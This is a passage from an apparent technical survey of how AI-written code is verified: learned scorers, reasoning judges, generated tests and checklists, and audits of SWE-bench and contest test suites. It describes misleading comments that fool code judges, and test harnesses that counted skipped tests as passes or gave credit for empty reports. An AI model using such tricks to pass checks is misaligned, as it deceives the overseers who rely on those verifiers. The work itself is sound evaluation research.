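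Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler partly uses length and keywords as signs of quality. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't prove it, because the programs come from different problems. Hard problems tend to need longer programs, and policies fail them more often, so the wrong programs would be longer even if length had no effect on the score. The policy's written reasoning was also 38% longer in the groups where a wrong program scored highest. If the scorer received only the extracted code, that reasoning couldn't have affected the score, and its extra length suggests the problems were harder. Scoring the same program with and without added harmless lines would show whether length itself affects the score.

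A scorer may pick up such cues because they are often useful. Paul and colleagues trained a version of their 8B scorer with only readability pairs in the code stage, and it still chose the correct program in 76.6% of their correctness pairs. Cleaner code may be correct more often. But this result doesn't show that the scorer judged correctness by appearance, because its starting model already knew a lot about code, and changes that improve readability often fix behaviour too.

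### Text that misdescribes the program

Style can mislead a verifier by accident, and comments can also be written to mislead it deliberately. Venkatkrishna and colleagues made six altered copies of each of their 3,000 held-out easy lists, for a total of 18,000. Some alterations add text that makes the wrong programs look more trustworthy, and the others make the correct program look less trustworthy. None of them changes what a program does.

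Because the originals are available for comparison, any consistent fall in accuracy shows that the judge relies on the added text. The table gives the percentage of lists in which the judge found the correct program. Guessing would find it in 32.1% of them.

| Judge | Reasoning limit in tokens | Original lists | Altered lists | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 4,000 | 42.7 | 31.2 | 11.5 |
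| 1.5 billion | 16,000 | 49.6 | 41.0 | 8.6 |
| 7 billion | 4,000 | 59.5 | 44.0 | 15.5 |
| 7 billion | 16,000 | 74.8 | 65.0 | 9.8 |
| 14 billion | 4,000 | 73.2 | 58.1 | 15.1 |
| 14 billion | 16,000 | 88.0 | 83.7 | 4.3 |

Every judge lost accuracy, but more reasoning reduced the loss at every size, and the 14B judge benefited most. The raw drops in accuracy understate the advantage of larger judges, because a weak judge starts closer to guessing. With the 16,000-token limit, the 1.5B judge lost half of its lead over guessing, the 7B judge just under a quarter, and the 14B judge 8%. A long reasoning budget probably lets a judge check the code against the claim in a comment, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

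The training method mattered too. The 14B judge trained by DPO matched the full recipe on near misses but lost 11.5 points on the altered lists, compared with 4.3 for the full recipe. The 14B judge that never learned from its own wrong verdicts lost 13.5 points. A developer who picks DPO because it is cheaper and finds subtle bugs equally well may therefore get a judge that comments can mislead more easily.

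Paul and colleagues ran scorers on pairs from the same altered set, so these percentages aren't comparable with the 14B judge's 83.7% on lists.

| Scorer | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 72.0 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 73.3 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 62.2 | 63.1 | 63.0 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.7 |
| Skywork-V2-0.6B | 47.1 | 42.7 | 44.3 |

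For most of these scorers, the table shows lower accuracy but not how much the added text contributed to it, because Paul and colleagues don't give results on the same pairs without the alterations. AceCodeRM-7B got 54% on CodeJudgeBench's separate attempts, which had no misleading additions, so the added text isn't needed to explain a score near 60% here.

CodeScaler-8B leads Skywork-V2-8B by 15 to 18 points, although the two were level on Paul and colleagues' own correctness pairs. Training on test-labelled code may have made CodeScaler more resistant to misleading text. The training may also have made it better at comparing contest programs, which most of its training pairs contained.

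Skywork-V2-0.6B is the exception, scoring below 50% in all three languages. Like UltraRM-13B on near misses, it tended to score the wrong program higher, most likely because of the added text.

### Renaming and compressing the code

Text that says a program is correct gives the reader a reason to prefer it, even if the reason is false, but renaming a variable doesn't. In the counting function, replacing `numbers` with `a` and `count_at_least` with `f` wouldn't change how the program behaves, as long as callers use the new name. The verifier would lose a hint about what the function should do, but the task and the code would still contain everything it needs.

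Before choosing their six alterations, Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried twelve on reasoning models that they hadn't trained as judges, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model compared a correct and an incorrect program, first as written and then with an alteration. The team measured how often the verdict changed and what share of those changes favoured the incorrect program. If the alterations had no systematic effect, that share should be about 0.5.

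Renaming the identifiers in the correct program gave an average share of 0.56, and compressing its code by removing spacing and shortening names gave 0.51, compared with 0.76 for the most misleading text. The two code rewrites therefore did little to push verdicts in one direction, and neither was included in the final set.

A weakness of this measure is that it doesn't reflect how many verdicts change. If one alteration causes 10 changes, 8 of them towards the wrong program, its share is 0.8 and the model gives 6 more wrong answers than before. If another causes 200 changes, 110 of them towards the wrong program, its share is only 0.55, but the model gives 20 more wrong answers. A share near 0.5 could also mean that renaming changed many individual verdicts but left the total number of wrong answers about the same.

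This may explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, one led by Haroon and one by Lyu, as evidence that models that predict the results of running code are brittle when the code is rewritten without changing its meaning. A model can be brittle without favouring the wrong program. The renaming check also covers only judges that reason in writing. A scorer can't work out in writing what a renamed variable holds, so it could react differently.

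For the most misleading text, the share of verdict changes that favoured the wrong program rose from 0.60 for the 7B model to 0.86 for the 32B model. Larger models might be more easily misled, or they might change their verdicts at random less often, so that the text causes most of the changes that remain.

### Training on altered programs

One defence is to include misleading text in the training data. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried this with 1.5B-parameter judges, altering a quarter of the training lists. They placed the alterations at random on correct and incorrect programs so that a judge couldn't learn to treat praise itself as a sign of a bug.

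The training hardly helped. For four of the five training methods, accuracy on the altered test lists changed by less than one point. With the full recipe, the judge scored 34.1%. The 16,000-token judge trained only on unaltered lists scored higher, at 41.0%, though the two may have had different reasoning limits. A judge this small has little skill to protect, since even 41% is only nine points above guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same training would help a judge with 14 billion weights, or a scorer.

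## How tests catch bugs and how they miss them

A test-based verifier checks only a program's outputs, so comments, variable names and length can't mislead it. Its mistakes come from the choice of inputs, the expected outputs, and the software that runs the code. Such mistakes are common even in leading benchmarks. In 2026, stronger tests rejected about one in five solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents. Many of the benchmark's other tests reject correct solutions.

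### Running a test, step by step

A test-based verifier sets up an environment with the right language version and packages, runs the program on a chosen input under a time limit, and compares the output with the expected one.

Each step can go wrong. For the counting function, which should count the elements that are at least k, the effects would be:

| Fault in the test | Correct program | `>` version |
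|---|---|---|
| No element equals k | passes | passes |
| Expects 1 for [3, 5, 8] and k = 5 | fails | passes |
| Calls a helper function that the task never mentions | fails | fails |
| Runs on an overloaded machine that sometimes exceeds the time limit | sometimes fails | sometimes fails |

A wrong expected output does the most harm here, because it reverses the verdict.

Some tasks also have more than one right answer. If the task is to order courses so that prerequisites come first, many orders may be valid, but a verifier that compares the output with one stored order will reject the others. Such tasks need a *checker*, a small program that tests whether an output meets the requirements.

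### The arithmetic of missed bugs

If a random test triggers a bug with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 25, this is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. Rarer bugs need far more tests:

| Chance that one test triggers the bug | Missed by 25 tests | Missed by 100 | Missed by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | under 0.01% | almost never |
| 1% | 78% | 37% | under 0.01% |
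| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

How likely random tests are to catch the `>` bug depends on their inputs. With lists of ten whole numbers from 1 to 100, 25 random tests all miss it about 8% of the time. If the numbers go up to a million, all 25 tests miss it more than 99.9% of the time.

A tester who reads "at least k" can catch the bug without relying on luck by picking a list that contains k, such as [3, 5, 8] with k = 5. The `>` version fails this test. This single boundary test distinguishes the two versions, but it would not catch a different bug, such as a crash on an empty list.

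Random tests can also be less varied than the formula assumes. Suppose 2% of a generator's inputs trigger each of half the bugs, and none trigger the other half, perhaps because the generator never produces an empty list. The average is still 1%, but 25 tests miss 80% of the bugs, and no number of tests will find more than half. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, treat this as a correlation ρ between tests and derive an approximate ceiling on the detection rate:

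1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

If each test has a 1% chance of catching a bug (p = 1%) and the correlation between tests is 0.01 (ρ = 0.01), the detection rate can't exceed 63%, however many tests are run. In an experiment on faulty contest programs, the detection rate did level off below 100% as the number of random tests grew.

The same arithmetic applies to faulty tests. If each of 25 tests has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, a correct program has a 22% chance of failing the suite. With 100 such tests, the chance is 63%. Adding tests can therefore catch more bugs but also reject more correct programs.

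### Error rates of contest tests

A test suite's *true-positive rate* is the share of correct programs it accepts, and its *true-negative rate* is the share of incorrect programs it rejects. Measuring these rates requires programs already known to be correct or incorrect. Programming contests supply such programs because contest sites judge every submission with their own tests, which they usually keep private.

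*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1.72 million judged submissions to 10,166 problems to check CodeContests, a large public dataset. Its creators had produced many of its tests by altering existing ones, and only 67.1% of the resulting tests had inputs that obeyed their problem's rules. For more than 4,000 problems, the suite accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs. The two main causes were invalid inputs and missing checkers.

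Wang and colleagues used two language-model agents to replace the tests. One writes a program that generates inputs, including corner cases and very large ones, and the other writes a program that checks each input against the problem's rules. A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs. Although the new suites had about 25 tests per problem instead of 101, they reached 90% on both rates for over 80% more problems than the old ones.

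Venkatkrishna and colleagues used this 90% threshold to choose problems for their judges. It is a sensible filter, but a suite that only just meets it can still accept many wrong programs when most programs are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 programs were correct, the suite would accept 90 of them and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half the programs it accepted would be wrong.

Later work has improved the rates further. *CodeContests-O* (2026) puts the original dataset's average true-negative rate at 81.52%, so nearly one wrong program in five passed. Generating more of the CodeContests+ tests raised the rate to 89.35%, but the larger set of tests also rejected more correct programs. A method that revises the tests in several rounds reached 90.89% while accepting 89.37% of correct programs. *AetherCode* (2025) combined automatic generation with expert curation, and its tests accepted every correct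 solution and rejected every wrong one that its team had collected. A new program may still contain a bug that none of those solutions had.

Stronger tests have caught faulty programs that benchmarks had passed. HumanEval, the collection of short Python exercises from earlier sections, originally had fewer than ten tests per exercise. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus gave it and a similar benchmark about 80 times as many, and pass rates fell by 15%. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a newer collection of contest problems, and submitted them to the practice site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

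### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a project's code and a report of a problem, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that came with the human fix. Programmers wrote those tests to check that fix, so the tests may miss mistakes in other patches.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied passing patches from three agents. The benchmark ran only the test files that the human repair had changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the human repair, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong.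 They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher rate among 30 leading agents. They had a language model write tests for code that the repair affected but the existing tests never ran. The model also wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed the tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

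One task was to change how Django, the web framework, passes a password to a database program. The human repair converts the password to text first, because the operating system accepts only text there. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. A test with a numeric password exposed them. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so some of the 19.78% may have failed because of requirements the task didn't state. Yu and colleagues rewrote tests that seemed tied to the human repair, but language models often judged which tests those were.

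Other tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

- **Tests tied to one implementation (35.5%).** In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct patch without it fails immediately.
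- **Tests of unstated requirements (18.8%).** In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the tests cover three reported problems, but the description covers only one.
- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, so it can't be extended to all 500. But even if the other 362 tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

Yu and colleagues examined patches that passed and found tests that were too weak, while OpenAI examined tasks that a model often failed and found tests that were too strict. Together, the audits suggest that both errors are common and that this benchmark can overstate a model's performance on some tasks and understate it on others. OpenAI also found that leading models could recall some of the human repairs from training. In February 2026, it said it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended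 the harder SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check flagged 200 tasks, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249. Overly strict tests and vague task descriptions were again among the main problems. The engineers also found that tests checked too little in 9.4% of all tasks.

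The software that runs and scores the tests can fail too. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 267 tasks from several agent benchmarks before using them. They removed all 37 that came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 35 of those, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, repeated runs gave opposite verdicts on the same solution. They also removed three SWE-bench tasks in which an empty test report could earn full credit.

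### Tests written by language models

When no tests exist, a developer can ask a language model to write them. The simplest method is to ask for both inputs and expected outputs. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites a finding that the share of model-written unit tests that are invalid is often 34% to 62%. Ma and colleagues used this method to have three open models write 50 tests per contest problem, and the tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs.

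A safer method has the model write only the inputs and runs a known correct solution to get the outputs. On problems from the contest site AtCoder, this raised the share of problems where 50 tests caught every known wrong program from 11% to 23%. That standard is demanding because the full collection has about 37 wrong programs per problem. Ma and colleagues' own method, which also shows the model correct and incorrect programs written by people, caught 91% of wrong programs but caught all of them on only 33% of problems.

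When developers have no correct solution to check tests against, they often have a model write several solutions and several tests, then keep the tests that the solutions pass. *Consistency Meets Verification* reports that cross-checking of this kind increased the share of valid tests by 7% to 39% compared with a simpler method. Cross-checking removes mistakes that occur in only a few attempts.

Keeping only tests that agree with a model's solutions doesn't remove a mistake that most attempts share. If the solutions and tests both treat "at least k" as "more than k", the solutions pass, and the filter keeps tests that reject the correct program.

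A majority vote has the same weakness. If each of sixteen independent solutions has a 30% chance of making this mistake, the wrong answer gets a majority only about 3% of the time. If the chance is 60%, it gets a majority 72% of the time, or about 97% with a hundred solutions. Ma and colleagues found that models' errors cluster more than human errors do. Models' programs also passed the models' own tests more easily than official contest tests.

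High coverage doesn't solve the problem either. KodCode, one of the synthetic datasets that Zhu and colleagues used, requires the tests to run every branch of the solution. The list [3, 6, 8] with k = 5 does that for the counting function, since the condition is false for 3 and true for 6, but both versions return 2.

### How well generated tests rank programs

In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) examined whether model-written tests can identify the best program. They built two benchmarks, HE-R+ from HumanEval and MBPP-R+ from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. For each exercise, GPT-4o wrote programs of varying quality, some deliberately wrong. Ficek and colleagues then chose five whose pass rates were spread as evenly as possible from near 0% to 100%. They measured the pass rates with about 764 tests per exercise for HE-R+ and 109 for MBPP-R+.

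Each model wrote ten tests without seeing any of the programs, and the team ranked the programs by how many they passed. Scorers ranked the same programs by reading them. The table shows the percentage of the time each method put the best program first or the worst one last. Guessing would give 20%.

| Method | HE-R+, best first | MBPP-R+, best first | HE-R+, worst last | MBPP-R+, worst last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
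| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.2 | 60.1 | 73.8 | 68.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B, a scorer | 68.3 | 70.9 | 62.8 | 40.5 |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1 | 68.5 | 80.7 | 73.9 |
| AceCodeRM-32B, a scorer | 77.4 | 74.9 | 53.5 | 39.2 |
| Tests by o3-mini | 88.2 | 79.9 | 84.0 | 80.1 |

The scorer AceCodeRM-7B started from the same coding model that wrote the tests in the first row. It was almost 11 points better than those tests at finding the best program on MBPP, but 3 points worse on HumanEval. The tests were much better at finding the worst program, though that matters little to a developer who only wants the correct one. Tests from the reasoning model o3-mini, the strongest test writer, beat every scorer on all four measures.

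More tests helped some models more than others. Going from 5 to 25 tests raised the HE-R+ score of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, from 78.4% to 91.6%, but raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score only from 77.5% to 81.8%.

Models wrote worse tests when the prompt included a possibly incorrect solution. In an earlier version of their paper, Ficek and colleagues report that accuracy on HE-R+ fell from 83.8% to 73.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73.8% to 56.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. The models tended to write tests that the given solution would pass, even when the instructions warned them not to. Someone testing the `>` version should therefore give the model only the task.

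These results are weaker evidence about subtle bugs, because most of the wrong programs fail many of their tests. Ten tests that distinguish a correct program from one that passes 75% of tests may still miss a bug that appears only when an element equals k. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

### Agents that write a whole verifier

Yin and colleagues tested 19 newer models on a harder version of the job. An agent received a task and its environment, and had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. It could run its own trials first but saw neither the reference verifier nor the hidden test cases. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden cases, which include alternative correct solutions, near misses, and attempts to fool the verifier. Only 47 tasks involve software patches, and the rest involve calls to software tools or changes to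 the state of an environment.

Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The models rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions and accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. GPT-6-astra had the best overall balance, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. On the software patches, the models accepted only 40.2% of valid solutions on average.

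A broken verifier can look careful because it has a high rejection rate. For example, a program that always returns FAIL catches every bug. In detailed records for nine of the models, verifiers that rejected every case for their task produced 88% to 96% of all wrong rejections of valid solutions. This suggests that the agents usually wrote verifiers that either worked fairly well or were useless, rather than ones that were slightly too strict.

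Yin and colleagues traced some of these failures to requirements the agent had invented. For one Django task, a verifier rejected valid patches because they edited `__init__.py`. The agent had tried its verifier on a correct patch, but that patch changed a different file, so it passed and the mistake remained. To find the mistake, the agent needed to try a valid solution that differed from the one it had in mind. In other cases, the agent submitted the verifier without ever getting a correct solution to pass.

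Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is. Each model wrote only one verifier per task, so small differences between models may be due to chance. But the gap between rejecting and accepting appeared in all 19 models.

### Code that is hard to test

Execution-free scoring is most useful when good tests are missing or hard to run. A changed function may depend on a private database, a paid service or a library that is no longer available. As Venkatkrishna and colleagues note, even building a working environment can be difficult for compiled languages without mature package managers. A scorer can still assess the function from its source code, although it may miss a bug that depends on code it isn't given.

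Code that can be run may still take a lot of computation to test. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran programs more than 300 million times on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores to measure the error rates of their contest tests. Contest programs are small and need little set-up, whereas a large project may need to be compiled, connected to other services and reset before every test.

Another problem with tests is that, for open-ended tasks, someone has to turn the request into exact expected outputs. A scorer doesn't need those outputs or a particular function name, so it could accept a correct pylint patch that lacks `get_annotation`. But it can't recover a requirement that is missing from what it reads. In the SymPy task, a scorer given only the description would have no more information about the other two problems than the agent had.

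A scorer's accuracy is also hardest to measure on code without tests. Training labels and measured accuracies come mostly from programs that someone could run, so a developer who uses a scorer on untestable code has to assume that its accuracy carries over. Experts could check that assumption by reviewing a sample of its scores by hand, but they miss subtle bugs too.

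## Scorers and tests choosing among the same candidates

When choosing among the same candidate programs, a good scorer usually matches or beats tests written by a language model, and it uses fewer resources. But model-written tests make weak use of running the code, and some of the winning scorers read records that include the output of code an agent ran. In the one experiment that measured the combination in detail, using scores and tests together worked better than using either alone.

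The selection experiments below all use best-of-N. The benchmark's own tests, which the verifiers don't see, determine whether the chosen attempt is correct.

### Contest programs

Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. The model, ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, wrote eight programs for each problem. CURE had the same model write eight tests, ran every program on every test, and kept the program that passed the most tests. CodeScaler read each program once and kept the one with the highest score.

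On LiveCodeBench, CURE's pick was correct for 43.6% of problems and CodeScaler's for 41.3%. Skywork-V2-8B, the general-purpose scorer that CodeScaler started from, reached 37.7%. CodeScaler scored 36.8% on CodeContests, 80.1% on MBPP and 13.3% on CodeForces, and Zhu and colleagues describe it as comparable to CURE across the four benchmarks. Their paper gives two different averages for CodeScaler, 42.88 and 44.15, which differ by more than half the gap between CURE and CodeScaler on LiveCodeBench. The results therefore support only the conclusion that the two are roughly tied.

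The difference in speed is much clearer. These are the times for 467 CodeForces problems on one graphics processor:

| Step | CURE | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 979.3 s | none |
| Running programs | 516.7 s | none |
| Scoring programs | none | 146.1 s |
| Average per problem | 3.20 s | 0.31 s |

CURE spends about two thirds of its time writing tests. If the tests already existed, running them would take 1.1 seconds per problem, about 3.5 times as long as scoring. The table leaves out the time to write the eight programs, which is the same for both methods. If writing them took ten seconds per problem, CURE would take 13.2 seconds in total, only 28% longer than the 10.3 seconds for scoring.

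Running M tests on N programs takes N × M runs, which is 64 here, while a scorer reads only N programs, so the gap widens with more candidates and tests.

A 7-billion-parameter model wrote CURE's tests, so tests from a stronger model might well have won on accuracy. In Ficek and colleagues' comparison, described in the previous section, tests written by the reasoning model o3-mini beat every scorer.

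### Repairs to software projects

Shum and colleagues compared five verifiers on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 32 attempts per task. Two of them, Agentless and the test-based part of the DeepSWE system, have a language model write tests that reproduce the reported problem, then rank the patches by how many tests they pass. The other three are scorers that read the agent's trajectory: one from the SWE-Gym project, one from DeepSWE, and Shum and colleagues' own SWE-RM. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each verifier's chosen attempt solved, for two coding models.

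| How the attempt was chosen | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no selection | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| Agentless, tests | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| DeepSWE, tests | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| SWE-Gym, scorer | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE, scorer | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM, scorer | 62.0 | 74.6 |

On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, SWE-RM beat the better test-based method by 7.0 points, or 35 tasks. It also did better on attempts by a third model, OpenHands-LM-32B, scoring 48.8% versus 44.2%.

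These results are good evidence that SWE-RM selects well, but they give little reason to think that methods that run code can't. The generated tests hardly improved on a single attempt, and with Qwen3-Coder-Max, Agentless did worse than no selection. The two older scorers did no better, so SWE-RM was compared with methods that gained almost nothing from having 32 attempts to choose from.

SWE-RM had far more training data than the older scorers. It learned from about 100,000 trajectories in roughly 170 projects, compared with 2,636 trajectories in 11 projects for SWE-Gym's scorer. It can also read much longer trajectories, up to 256,000 tokens, while SWE-Gym's scorer stops at 32,000 and DeepSWE's at 76,000. An attempt that is too long for a scorer gets no score, so the scorer can't choose it. Shum and colleagues measured the effect by changing the limit:

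| Token limit | Attempts the scorer could read | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

With a 32,000-token limit, the scorer could read only one attempt in eight. SWE-Gym's scorer probably had the same problem, which would help explain why the attempts it chose did no better than a single attempt.

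### Good selection with an AUC of 0.768

On Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts, SWE-RM's AUC was only 0.768, meaning that a random correct attempt outscored a random incorrect one about 77% of the time. Selection can still work well at that level because only the top-ranked attempt has to be correct, and a task may have many correct attempts.

A simple model gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that for a given task, each correct attempt beats each wrong one with probability 0.768, or odds of about 3.3 to 1. Treat first place as a lottery in which every correct attempt holds 3.3 tickets and every wrong one holds a single ticket. This extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole lists. With c correct attempts and w wrong ones,

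P(first place is correct) = 3.3c / (3.3c + w)

| Correct attempts out of 32 | Random choice | Choice by score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 88% | 96% |
| 16 | 50% | 77% |
| 4 | 13% | 32% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The largest gain in the table is for tasks that the coding model solves half the time. Choosing among attempts gains nothing when they all fail or all succeed. SWE-RM's overall gain of 7.6 points would fit a coding model that solves most tasks on nearly every attempt and fails most of the rest nearly every time.

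Shum and colleagues calculated the real AUC over all 16,000 attempts together rather than within each task, so a scorer can also raise its AUC by recognising easy tasks. This may explain why, for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, SWE-Gym's scorer and SWE-RM had almost the same AUC (0.776 and 0.783), but the attempts they chose solved 51.2% and 62.0% of tasks. The token limit may also have contributed.

Selection may add less when the candidates come from stronger models. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The chosen attempts solved 78.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5's attempts alone. A perfect verifier would have reached 84.4%. However, there were only three attempts per task to choose from, fewer than in Shum and colleagues' experiment.

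### Test results in the trajectory

SWE-RM runs no code when it scores an attempt, but its input includes every command the agent ran and the response to each. If the agent ran the project's tests, or its own script to reproduce the bug, the results are in that input. Part of SWE-RM's lead over generated tests may therefore come from code that the agent ran, so the lead doesn't show that reading code beats running it.

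Shum and colleagues don't report results for SWE-RM with the command output removed. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, in *R2E-Gym*. They trained a scorer with 14 billion weights on 5,700 trajectories, and two more scorers with parts of the input missing. For every SWE-bench Verified task, each scorer chose among 26 attempts by a coding agent that solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt.

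| What the scorer read | Verdicts that were right | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Trajectory without the agent's written thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Selection improved on a single attempt by 8.4 points with the full trajectory and by 3.2 points with only the patch, so more than half of the gain depended on seeing how the agent had worked.

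Removing the agent's thoughts lowered performance by only 1.4 points, which suggests that the commands and their output mattered more for selection. That output includes test results, but also source files the agent opened, which would help any reviewer understand the patch. The experiment doesn't separate the two, so it's unclear how much of the scorer's success came from execution.

Jain and colleagues emphasize the agent's thoughts more. They examined a case in which the scorer had accepted an incorrect repair to SymPy, using the scorer's attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. The two passages with the most attention were the agent's reports that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked. Another highly weighted passage was the output of a script the agent had run, which printed "SUCCESS" for two examples.

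This is a single case, and high attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage changed the verdict. But it illustrates two plausible ways a trajectory could mislead a scorer. An agent can be too confident about its own work, and its checks can miss the bug. The concern about thoughts has some support, since removing them lowered the share of right verdicts by 3.0 points, almost as much as removing everything except the patch.

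### Comparing verifiers without the trajectory

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by hiding the trajectory from every verifier. Each verifier received the task, the final patch, and any material its method had prepared in advance, such as tests.

Their own method prepares a checklist. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes about twenty requirements, each with a weight from 1 to 3. The requirements cover the size of the change, the behaviour that the task asks for, likely problems when the code runs, and forms of cheating such as weakening the project's tests. GPT-5 then reads each patch and gives every requirement a mark sᵢ of 0 or 1. With weights wᵢ, the patch's score is

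S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For the counting function, a checklist might require the program to count elements greater than k (weight 3), count elements equal to k (weight 3), and return 0 for an empty list (weight 2). The correct version would score 1, and the version using `>` would score 5/8, or 0.63. Without the second requirement, both would score 1. Like a test suite, a checklist depends on someone thinking of the boundary case.

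The method never runs the candidate patches, although the agent that writes the checklist has a command line and could run code while exploring the repository.

Two coding models made 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. The percentages of tasks solved were:

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2 | 47.6 |
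| Generated tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Most similar to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5's score for the patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Checklist | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The checklist won with both models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the tests, but they did barely better than choosing the patch most like the others, a method that doesn't check correctness. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that generated tests have to run in the project's environment and distinguish good patches from bad ones. If the agent failed to produce a test file, every patch for that task scored zero.

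When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklist from the task description alone, without access to the repository, the result fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's. The 4.0-point drop is larger than the checklist's lead over GPT-5's direct score on those patches. The quality of the checklist writer also mattered. With checklists written by Qwen3-32B, choosing among Qwen3-Coder's patches solved only about 43% of tasks, not much better than random choice.

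The checklist was also cheaper, costing about $0.29 per task to write and use to grade 16 patches, compared with $0.52 for generated tests. In both cases, most of the money went on preparing the checklist or tests rather than checking the patches.

On Qwen3-32B's patches, the checklist scores had an AUC of 0.886. This isn't comparable with SWE-RM's 0.768, because Qwen3-32B solves only 22.6% of tasks in one attempt, and a weaker model's failures may be easier to recognise.

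Some patches passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. In an analysis of 100 tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review the objections to such patches. GPT-5 classed 54% of the objections as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It attributed the other 46% to faults in the checklist, such as insisting on one particular way to fix the problem. GPT-5 had also done the original grading, so this isn't an independent check. But SWE-bench Verified's tests do accept some wrong patches, and a verifier that correctly rejects one gets no credit for it in the table.

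### Showing the output to a judge

An experiment can measure the value of execution more directly by giving the same judge the same programs with and without their output. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did this with votes from a website where people compare programs written by two anonymous language models. Visitors can run both programs, edit the code and try out the results before voting.

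The resulting benchmark, BigCodeReward, has about 4,700 votes. A judge has to predict whether the voter preferred program A, preferred program B, or considered them equal, so guessing evenly among the three would be right a third of the time. The output can be text, a plot, or a screenshot of a web page or game. Accuracy, in percent, for five of the fifteen judges was:

| Judge | All tasks, code only | All tasks, with output | Problem solving, code only | Problem solving, with output |
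|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | 43.8 | 57.5 |
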